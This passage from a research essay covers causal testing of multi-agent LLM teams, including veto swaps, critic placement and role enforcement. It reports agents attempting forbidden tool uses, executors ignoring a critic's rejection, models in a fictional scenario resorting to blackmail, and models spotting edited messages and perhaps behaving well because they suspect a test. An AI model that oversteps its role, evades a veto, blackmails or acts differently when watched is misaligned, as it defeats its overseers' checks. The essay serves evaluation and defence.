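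The 12,392 runs used eight models and covered peer review (6,632 runs), court cases (3,840) and inquiries (1,920). The prompt always gave the role's title and the task, and in half the runs it also listed the role's duties.

| Duty | Failure | Range across models, title only | All models, title only | All models, duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh | decision follows a generic majority against the conference's real decision | 20–71% | 48% | 28% |
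| Verify | ruling repeats the false fact | 0–7% | 3% | 3% |
| Relay | report cites a claim without either limitation | 20–65% | 47% | 33% |

Across both prompts, judges repeated the false fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. This doesn't show that they checked the record, because the cases are real and a model could have remembered them. A tester could check whether judges use the record by changing it so that it contradicts the real case. A judge that relies on the record should follow the altered version.

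Listing the duties didn't reduce the number of repeated errors, but it raised the share of rulings that explicitly corrected the lawyer from 9% to 25%. It also made committee chairs cite more of the claims, so Xie and colleagues compared results on the 723 claims cited under both prompts. The share of these claims that lost both limitations fell from 46% to 33%, so the improvement didn't come only from citing different claims.

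These percentages depend on who labels the reports. On a sample of parliamentary reports, three human annotators' estimates of how often limitations were lost ranged from 14% to 85%. With one annotator's labels, the benefit of listing the duties disappeared. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a real committee report would lose a limitation.

The software around a model also affects its behavior. On 20 difficult inquiries, with the duties listed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept at least one limitation on 27% of cited claims when run in the main test software and 69% when run in DeepSeek's own software. A result about a role may therefore not apply to the same model in different software.

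### Counting votes or judging the paper

The peer-review test comes closest of the three to testing a description, because it distinguishes a chair that follows the majority of reviewers from one that judges the paper on its merits. These two rules normally give the same answer.

In the control runs, three detailed reviews supported the conference's real decision and one generic review opposed it. The final decision matched the majority in 99% of these runs, which could mean either that the chairs followed the majority or that they judged the papers well. In the reversed runs, three generic reviews opposed the real decision and one detailed review supported it. GLM-5.3 followed the majority on 71% of papers and Claude Opus 5 on 20%. "Follows the majority" therefore describes GLM-5.3 fairly well in this role and Claude Opus 5 poorly.

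A model may also agree with the majority because it would reach the same decision from the paper alone. Given only the paper, the models disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time. Adding the reversed reviews raised this to 48%, so the reviews account for about 17 percentage points. The increase was 47 points for GLM-5.3 and zero for Claude Opus 5. When the duties were listed, the reversed reviews no longer made the models more likely overall to agree with the majority.

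However, that prompt also reduced agreement with the well-argued majority in the control runs from 99% to 91%, and from 97% to 83% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from agents distrusting majorities in general, not from weighing arguments better.

It's also unclear whether following the generic majority was wrong. In a pilot with four papers, two experts compared the dissenter's review with one from the majority. They found the dissenter's individual points accurate more often, but one expert judged the majority side better grounded on all four papers and the other on three. Removing the numerical scores hardly changed how often the models followed the majority, so the models were responding to the text of the reviews. They also followed larger majorities more often. In a smaller test on 30 papers, four models followed a 2-to-1 majority 28% of the time, a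 3-to-1 majority 53% and a 4-to-1 majority 62%.

### Can the second chair overrule the first?

In each peer-review run, the same model plays both the area chair and the program chair. The program chair reads the area chair's recommendation, along with the same paper, reviews and authors' reply that the area chair read. In the reversed runs without the list of duties, the program chair's decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Xie and colleagues conclude that the tendency to follow the majority starts with the area chair and passes through the program chair.

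The program chair may be a rubber stamp, but its agreement with the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases doesn't establish that. A program chair that ignored the recommendation and judged the documents for itself would still agree most of the time, because it is the same model reading the same documents. To interpret the 933 cases, we would need to know how often two independent area chairs agree. If they agree 99% of the time, we should expect about 933 agreements even from a program chair that never uses the recommendation.

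The program chair may be able to overrule recommendations but rarely have a reason to, so high agreement doesn't show that it can't. It departed from the recommendation in the other 11 cases. When its prompt told it to override recommendations that merely count votes, it departed in 48 of 939 cases, although one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted for 28 of the 48.

Swapping the recommendation while leaving the reviews unchanged would settle whether the program chair follows the recommendation or judges for itself, since its decision would change only if it follows the recommendation. This is like swapping the critic's verdict in the planner, critic and executor example.

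The existing runs contain suitable recommendations. In 441 pairs of control and reversed runs, the final decision changed with the reviews, and the recommendation almost always changed too. However, a recommendation from a control run discusses reviews that the program chair in the reversed run can't see, so the chair might reject it just because it doesn't match the reviews in that run.

A better source is a recommendation from another model that read the same documents. In the reversed runs, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5 must have reached different final decisions on at least 60 of the 118 papers, given how often each followed the majority. A tester could give GLM-5.3's program chair the recommendation that Claude Opus 5 wrote for the same paper. The swap would still change the writing style, and GLM-5.3's own area chair might never write such a message. Rerunning that area chair until it reached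 the opposite conclusion would avoid both problems but could take many runs.

The tester should also vary the quality of the inserted recommendation. The program chair should overrule a recommendation based only on counting votes and accept a well-argued one. If it follows both, its veto isn't working, and if it ignores both, the area chair is redundant.

### Removing or moving a critic

*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested a critic in different positions with Biomni, an agent that plans and runs analyses of biological data, on 50 open-ended research questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives averages over three runs.

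| Model | No critic | Critic after the first plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

The claim that the critic improves the answer is therefore true of only one of these four arrangements, and even there the effect was mixed. In one run, the critic raised the scores of 16 answers by more than half a point and lowered those of 9.

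Panigrahi and colleagues also report that a final critic helped most with answers that had scored badly without one. Some of this is probably chance, because they grouped the questions by their scores in a single run. Answers that happen to score unusually low in one run tend to score higher in the next, with or without a critic.

A critic made a more consistent difference in STRIDES, a team of seven agents that designs studies of government policies. The critic reviews a trial analysis of made-up data and can send the work back for revision. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored the team's designs from 0 to 1 by comparing them with those of published studies. Including the critic raised the overall score for all 12 models, by 0.007 for Grok-4 at the least and 0.102 for Claude Sonnet 4 at the most. But the part of the score for explaining the policy's effect fell for seven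 of the models.

Some of these figures need checking. For Qwen3-235B, adding the critic raised all seven parts of the score by between 6.6% and 7.2%. Parts that measure such different things would not normally rise by such similar proportions. The paper also gives two different overall scores for GLM-4.6.

Neither experiment separates the critic's judgement from the extra work it triggers. A critic that always wrote "check this again" might have had the same effect. Shi and colleagues let one model, Kimi-K2, make six attempts on its own and kept the best. This raised its score from 0.415 to 0.446, while the full team reached 0.519. So repeated attempts alone are unlikely to explain all of the team's advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

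Removing the critic also biases the test, as any deletion does, because the other agents then work in a situation they don't normally face. A tester could instead keep the critic and change its feedback, for example by replacing a specific objection with a general request to try again, which would allow the same number of revisions. If the specific objection led to better work than the general request, that would be evidence that the critic contributes more than another attempt.

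### Putting errors into the documents

In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) changed what agents pass on instead of removing the agents. They point out that an agent's output can have several parts with different purposes, so removing the agent mixes up the effects of those parts. They mainly studied MetaGPT, the simulated software company, and divided its intermediate documents into 12 features, such as the task statement, the data structures and the programming language.

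The researchers started with programming problems that the team of agents had solved. A language model wrote a realistic error for one or more features, and the researchers substituted it and reran the system to find the smallest sets of features whose corruption made the final program fail. Testing every combination would have taken too many runs, so they limited the sets to five features and the search to 100 runs per problem.

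The importance of a feature is

importance = average over problems of the sum of 1 ÷ (size of set)²,

where the sum covers every such set that contains the feature. A set with only one feature therefore adds 1 to that feature's sum, while a pair adds ¼ to the sum for each of its features.

The task statement and the data structures were among the five most important features in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In 97.1% of the sets that included the task statement, an error in it alone was enough to cause a failure. But in 78.8% of the sets that included the programming language, an error in it caused a failure only when other features were wrong too.

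Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that documents can each look correct but be incompatible. However, the experiment put an error into every feature in the set, so it supports a slightly different conclusion. The team could often cope with a wrong programming language, but not when another document was wrong as well. Someone who changed one document at a time would miss these failures, just as changing one vote among three critics would not change a majority decision.

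The rankings helped with repairs. The researchers took 18 failed problems from each of the 12 combinations and improved the three features ranked most important. This fixed 73.6% of the failures, compared with 27.8% when they improved three random features and 39.4% when they improved the three longest. But a low-ranked feature may still matter. Removing the four lowest-ranked features made little difference on three of the datasets, but on competition problems it reduced the success rate by 9% to 18%, relative to the original rate.

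These results are good evidence that later agents use the requirements and designs they receive. They are weaker evidence that each agent does what its title suggests, since the 12 features don't correspond to 12 agents. A failed program also doesn't show whether the programmer followed a bad design or was merely confused by it.

Replacing the design with a different correct one would be more informative. Suppose the original design sorts a list by merging smaller lists, and the tester replaces it with one that inserts items one at a time. If the programmer implements the design it receives, its code should use the new method. Both programs would pass the same tests, so the tester would have to check which method the code uses.

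### When nobody is responsible for the whole

In the experiments on role overstepping, agents did other agents' work. Agents can also cause harm by keeping to their own tasks, because the finished product may then go unchecked. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in groups are less likely to help in an emergency.

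One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, using five Anthropic models.

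Teams of Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore couldn't predict the gap on one task from the gap on the other.

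Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their prompts told them to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked better to appoint one programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document setting out the safety requirements. The reviewers' poor results suggest that a safety role may need the authority to fix problems as well as instructions to look for them.

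To see why these changes helped, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model label the transcripts for three behaviours: whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. They estimated how much of each improvement these behaviours could explain. The table shows the results for sepsis, averaged over the models.

| Change from the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Points left after accounting for the behaviours | Share explained |
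|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 4 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 | 6% |
| Safety document and lead | 32 | 12 | 62% |

The safety document seems to have worked differently from the lead, perhaps by making each programmer more cautious. On the news task, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, which was not a statistically significant share. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results much better than the news results.

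Even for sepsis, the explanation is less certain than the improvements. The researchers assigned the team structures at random, so the differences between structures are causal. But they observed the three behaviours without assigning them, and a team that tests its program may also be more careful in other ways. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

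A direct test would intervene on one of the behaviours. For example, the controller could run every team's finished program and show the results to a random half of the teams. If those teams fixed the problem, the main weakness would be that no agent had checked the results. If they saw the missed patients and still did nothing, the weakness would be that no agent took responsibility for acting.

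### A formal precedent with simpler agents

The closest formal precedent for testing a whole team comes from simulations whose agents follow simple rules. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* uses an epidemic on a grid, in which each agent is susceptible, infected or recovered, and infected agents can infect their neighbours. Large simulations like this are slow, so policymakers often want a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts only how many agents are in each state.

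The state map is easy to write because it just counts the agents. The intervention map is harder because, although a lockdown sets the infection rate to zero for a few steps in both models, the same infection and recovery rates can have different effects in each. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to translate the rates jointly with the surrogate, so that the two models agreed as closely as possible under intervention.

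Researchers tested three surrogates for an epidemic simulation: standard epidemic equations, a neural network, and a hybrid of both. They trained one version of each on simulations with and without lockdowns, and another only on simulations without them. On 1,000 new simulations that included lockdowns, the versions trained without lockdowns had larger squared errors than the versions trained on both, by a factor of 2.7 for the equations, 5.5 for the hybrid and 14 for the neural network. In one example, the hybrid wrongly predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.

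Training on lockdowns made the surrogates worse at predicting epidemics without lockdowns. The squared error was about 1.4 times as large for the neural network and the hybrid, and 4.2 times as large for the equations. A simple model may therefore have to give up some accuracy on runs without interventions to predict the effects of interventions well.

The paper also proves a limit on how often a surrogate can be badly wrong. The basic idea is that, if errors can't be negative,

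share of interventions with an error of at least ε ≤ average error ÷ ε.

If the average error is 0.01, for example, at most 10% of interventions can have an error of 0.1 or more. The paper's version of this limit uses a quantity that researchers can estimate from simulation runs even when they can't calculate the error directly. The average depends on the mix of interventions the researchers chose, so the limit applies only to that mix.

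For language-model teams, the results suggest that a description fitted to ordinary transcripts could poorly predict the effects of interventions. But the method trains a simple surrogate model until it fits, while a designer's description makes its predictions in advance. A good surrogate would therefore show that some simple model can predict the team's behavior, but it wouldn't show that the designer's description is right. The lockdown also affects every agent at once, so the experiment doesn't test any one agent's role.

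### What a complete test would still need

None of these studies is a complete causal-abstraction test of a language-model team. The table shows which steps of such a test each study carried out.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Reran the later steps | Inserted a value from another run | Compared results with a simple model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | reviews, legal arguments and witness evidence | yes | no, they prepared the text for the test | partly, by defining one failure for each duty |
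| Panigrahi and colleagues | presence and position of a critic | yes | no | no |
| Shi and colleagues | presence of a critic | yes | no | no |
| Lyu and colleagues | up to five features of the documents | yes | no, a model wrote the errors | no, they checked whether the program still worked |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | team structure and instructions | yes | no | no |
| *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* | rates of infection and recovery | yes | no | yes, but the agents were not language models |

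The experiment by Lyu and colleagues would need the fewest changes, because their software already replaces individual features and reruns the team. They could take the replacement designs from other successful runs and write down in advance what code each should produce. The peer-review runs by Xie and colleagues would be good for testing a veto, because swapping the area chair's recommendation requires rerunning only the program chair.

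## Does a passed test still hold when the system is in use?

A pass covers the models, prompts and controller code that the tester ran, the tasks they ran them on, and the values they inserted. Any of these can change once the team of agents is in use. If the planner, critic and executor passed every swap, "the executor obeys the critic" was accurate when tested, but it may not be after such a change.

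Customers might then start marking requests as urgent, which none of the test tasks did. On urgent requests, the executor might ignore the critic's verdict and run any plan it judges acceptable. Conversations might also become too long to fit into the model's input. The controller would then have to shorten the record, and "Rejected: this deletes live data" could become "the critic commented on the data", which leaves the executor without a verdict to follow.

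The operator might also replace the executor's model with a newer one that evaluates plans itself. This change is the hardest to notice because scores would stay the same, and only repeating the verdict swaps would reveal that the critic could no longer block plans.

These cases are invented, but there is some evidence that roles are fragile in these ways. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, had an automated judge rate whether agents' messages stayed within their roles on simulated office work. When only prompts defined the roles, 72.6% of messages stayed within them in teams of ten agents that shared one model, compared with 69.7% in teams of ten that used different models and 67.4% in teams of twelve with at least five families of models. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompts that reduced a model's bias stopped working when the researchers added more context.

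### Descriptions that hold over a range of conditions

Suppose the executor ignores 20% of rejections on email tasks and none on payment tasks. If 5% of rejections concern email, it ignores 1% of rejections overall. If the operator can guarantee that email never exceeds 15% of rejections, the executor ignores at most 3% overall. Without a limit, it could ignore up to 20%. These figures don't apply to types of task that the tester never measured.

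*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) applies the same idea to the theory by requiring a match in every environment within a chosen distance ε of the one that supplied the data. An environment is a probability distribution over the outside factors, such as the mix of tasks. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The 2017 definition of exact transformation assumes one fixed environment, while Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation requires a match in every environment.

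The method, DiRoCA, learns a state map T instead of checking one that a designer wrote. It looks for the T that minimises

the largest value, over all environments within ε, of the average error over interventions.

The paper proves two guarantees. One gives an ε large enough to include the true environment with a chosen probability, provided that extreme values are rare. For a model with d variables, where d is more than 2, this ε shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples. With six variables, halving ε takes 64 times as many samples.

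The other guarantee limits the error under the worst allowed shift:

worst-case error ≤ average over interventions of (r_h + ‖Z‖ + r_ℓ‖T‖)².

Here ‖Z‖ is the size of the mismatch on the original data, r_ℓ and r_h are the largest allowed shifts in the low-level and high-level data, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map can magnify a low-level shift. A map that magnifies small changes therefore has a weaker guarantee.

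The experiments used simulations (including one of lung cancer diagnosis), data from battery manufacturing, and coloured pictures of digits. Errors in the table are comparable only within a row, because the scales differ between rows.

| Test | Same method with ε = 0 | ε from the theory | Best-performing ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery data, noise added to every sample | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 |
| Coloured digits, noise added to every sample | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |
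| Linear lung cancer simulation, partly wrong intervention map | 305.5 | 459.1 | 304.1 |
| Linear lung cancer simulation, rules made non-linear | 338.7 | 500.1 | 327.4 |

The benefit was very large for the digits but modest for the batteries, where the results varied by about 150 in either direction. In the last two rows, the ε from the theory did worse than no protection. The best-performing ε did slightly better, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which value would perform best. Adding robustness also made results slightly worse in the linear simulations when there was little or no shift.

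The guarantees cover changes in the outside factors. They could therefore apply to a new mix of tasks, but not to a new executor model, because that changes the system's rules. They also require a linear state map, a known intervention map and known causal graphs, which nobody has for agents that exchange text. The paper includes no experiments on language models. The method averages error over interventions, so a map could have a low error even if it was wrong about forced rejections.

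### When a swapped message doesn't fit

Suppose the user asked for a meeting room and a plan swap inserts a plan that deletes customer records. The critic rejects it, as the description predicts, but perhaps only because the plan has nothing to do with the request. To find out, the tester can insert a harmless plan from another task, such as ordering stationery. If the critic rejects that as well, it may be reacting to the clash. (A sensible critic might well do this, in which case the description needs a rule about relevance.)

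A verdict swap can also go wrong in the opposite direction, if the executor ignores a rejection that seems out of place but would obey a real one. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of problem in single models. In a fictional scenario where models sometimes resorted to blackmail, the researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and other things into the models' written reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or the same model's other runs had little effect on the decision. The researchers also had the model generate alternatives at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

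Sentences from the same model's other runs left the nearby reasoning unchanged 27.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences generated on the spot. Interchange interventions also take their values from other runs, so a failed swap may mean that the inserted message was unconvincing, even if the designers' description of the system is true.

Models can sometimes detect edits to their earlier output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models simple preference questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. They then inserted text in which the model argued for the other option, and asked the model whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, detected 9% to 35% of these edits, depending on where they were, and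 never denied writing text that was its own. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the edits to its reasoning.

Models also returned to their original preference without reporting an edit. Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time when the edit was in its reasoning. Style differences mainly affected whether models noticed an edit, and conflicts with their preferences mainly affected whether they went along with it. In one experiment, the software added hidden tags to saved messages when reloading them, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own.

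When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue an edited conversation, the models almost never mentioned the edit. So if an executor doesn't mention that a message was swapped, that is only weak evidence that the message seemed natural. An agent that recognises a swap might also behave unusually well because it suspects a test.

G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that Llama-3.1-70B was more certain about the next word when reading its own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same questions. This held even when the researchers presented the replies as a user's words. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, and it doesn't appear in transcripts. Swapping in a message from a different model could therefore make the receiving agent's behaviour more random, and the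 problem may be worse with larger models.

Most of this evidence concerns a model reading text it supposedly wrote, so it applies most directly to swaps in an agent's own history, such as a planner's first draft in a revision loop. An executor has less basis for detecting a swapped message from a critic, since the executor didn't write the original. Swaps inside a single network have a similar weakness. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that these swaps often produce activations unlike any the network produces normally, which may or may not invalidate the conclusion.

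### Matched pairs of tasks

Chen and colleagues avoid mismatched messages by having the same agent write all the alternatives in the same context. A tester can do this if the critic sometimes approves and sometimes rejects the same plan. A reliable critic gives the same plan the same verdict each time, so the tester needs two tasks that differ as little as possible.

Suppose two users send identical requests to delete a folder. Only the critic can read the backup record, which lists a copy of the folder in one case but not the other. The planner writes the same plan for both, and the critic approves one and rejects the other with "Rejected: no backup exists". If the tester pastes this rejection into the approved run, it contradicts nothing that the executor can see. The verdict no longer depends on the plan alone, so the description will need an extra variable for the backup record.

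Plan swaps are harder to match. Even if the requests differ only in whether the folder is called "test" or "live", the inserted plan will name a folder the user didn't mention. The tester can measure the effect of this mismatch by also inserting a plan for a different harmless folder. If the critic approves that plan but rejects the one for the live folder, the mismatch doesn't explain the rejection.

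Matched pairs make each test more realistic, but a test that compares a deletion with a backup to a deletion without one covers only those cases. To make a broader claim, a tester needs many pairs, including pairs of urgent requests and pairs of long conversations.

### Checking whether the declared paths work

Software engineers also test a workflow in a different way, by checking whether the tests have exercised every part of it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) did this in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* for ten workflows built with OpenAI's software for agents. They used each workflow's code to build a graph of which agents could use which tools, which tools were off limits, and which agents could hand work to others. A language model then wrote requests intended to trigger each connection, with up to five attempts per connection.

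The requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers. (The paper's abstract gives different totals, which don't match the paper's count of the connections.) The requests also got agents to attempt 23 of 248 forbidden tool uses. In a financial research workflow, asking for a complete answer with verification included could make the planner call the verifier's tools itself. The researchers ran each test once, with a small model and simulated tools, so the rates are rough.

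This method can find a route around the critic that a causal test never triggers, but it can't show whether a message has any effect. If the executor reads the critic's verdict and ignores it, the work still passes from planner to critic to executor, and the team can have perfect coverage. The method can also miss errors in content. When the researchers made a tool return garbled data, an agent sometimes turned the data into a plausible answer and still passed.

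### Enforcing roles while the team runs

Maliha and colleagues check messages during use instead of beforehand. Their system, Agent Trajectory Control, gives each proposed message a score for how far it departs from its author's role:

E = αD_out + βD_leak + γD_ling + δD_logic.

D_out and D_leak use a numerical representation of the message to measure how much of it lies outside the agent's own role and how much resembles other agents' roles. D_ling counts forbidden types of statement, such as an instruction from an agent that should only retrieve facts. D_logic counts broken rules. The Greek letters are weights. The system has a model rewrite the message to fit the role, then scores the new version before other agents see it.

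In the teams of twelve, enforcement raised the share of messages judged consistent with the agents' roles from 67.4% to 93.5%, and the share of tasks completed from 59.2% to 76.4%. The best alternative, a fixed order of communication, reached 78.2% and 66.8%. When the researchers sent work through an agent without the authority to act on it, teams completed 68.4% of tasks with enforcement and 55.2% with the fixed order. Enforcement increased the average time per task from 24.3 seconds with prompts alone to 32.4 seconds.

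The task results are the strongest evidence. The role consistency ratings are weaker evidence because they came from an automated judge, and the drop in the score E is less informative because the system is designed to reduce it.

Enforcement can catch a violation on a type of task that nobody tested. But it won't catch an executor that judges plans for itself as long as its judgments match the critic's, because no rule is broken. Enforcement also changes the system, since a rewritten rejection may affect the executor differently from the original. The tester should therefore repeat the causal test with enforcement switched on.

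The table shows what each method should catch, based on how it works. No experiment has compared all three on the same team.

| Failure | Causal test | Structural coverage | Role enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor ignores the verdict and judges the plan | catches it with a verdict swap | misses it | misses it until the executor and critic disagree |
| Planner calls the executor's tool on unusual requests | misses it unless a test task triggers it | catches it if a generated request triggers it | catches it if the rules forbid it |
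| Critic starts writing plans in long conversations | misses it if the test conversations are short | misses it | catches it |
| Critic approves a dangerous plan in the correct format | catches it if the tested plans include a similar one | misses it | misses it |

### Do these tests extend the benefits of access to internals?

The benefits of access may extend from single models to teams, because much of what passes between agents is text that the controller can record and replace. Reruns can also take relatively little compute, because the tester regenerates only the steps after the replaced message. This let Chen and colleagues train a two-agent team with 37% fewer tokens than one standard method. An outside auditor could swap messages using the controller's code and ordinary access to the models, without their weights.

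Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, also argue for testing systems by changing their circumstances, because agents that reach the same result in different ways get the same score. They also point out that findings about a model's internals are hard to turn into general descriptions of behaviour. A causal test avoids this difficulty by starting from the designer's description.

Rare failures and hidden state weaken the case for relying on a passed test, and the number of combinations to test is another obstacle. If a team exchanges ten messages, there are 10 ways to replace one of them, 45 ways to replace two and 120 ways to replace three, for each choice of tasks. If each of five agents can run on any of three models, there are 243 versions of the team. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) proposes predicting from a trace which events matter most,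 so that testers can rerun those first. This could save money, but an unconfirmed prediction isn't enough to support a safety claim. Lee and colleagues, who favour studying the internals of agent teams, accept that large teams are expensive to analyse and that findings may not carry over to other teams or tasks.

This obstacle is less serious if testers can check the connections separately. Suppose the five agents form a chain and each reads only the message from the one before. With nine pairs of models for each of the four connections, 36 sets of tests could replace 243. After an upgrade, the tester would repeat only the tests that involve the new model. But if every agent reads the whole conversation, a new planner could affect how the executor responds to the critic, so testing each connection separately would no longer be enough.

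The case for message tests is therefore strongest when agents communicate through narrow, recorded channels. Even then, the tests can't show why an executor obeyed. An executor that recognised the inserted rejection and halted because it suspected a test would produce the same result as a working veto. Checking for this still requires access to the model's internals, or swaps realistic enough that the executor can't recognise them.

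For a veto, the operator can avoid part of the problem by having the controller block the tool unless the critic has approved the plan. The block would still work with a new executor model or a new type of task. The operator would still need to test the critic's judgement and use structural coverage to look for other ways to reach the tool.
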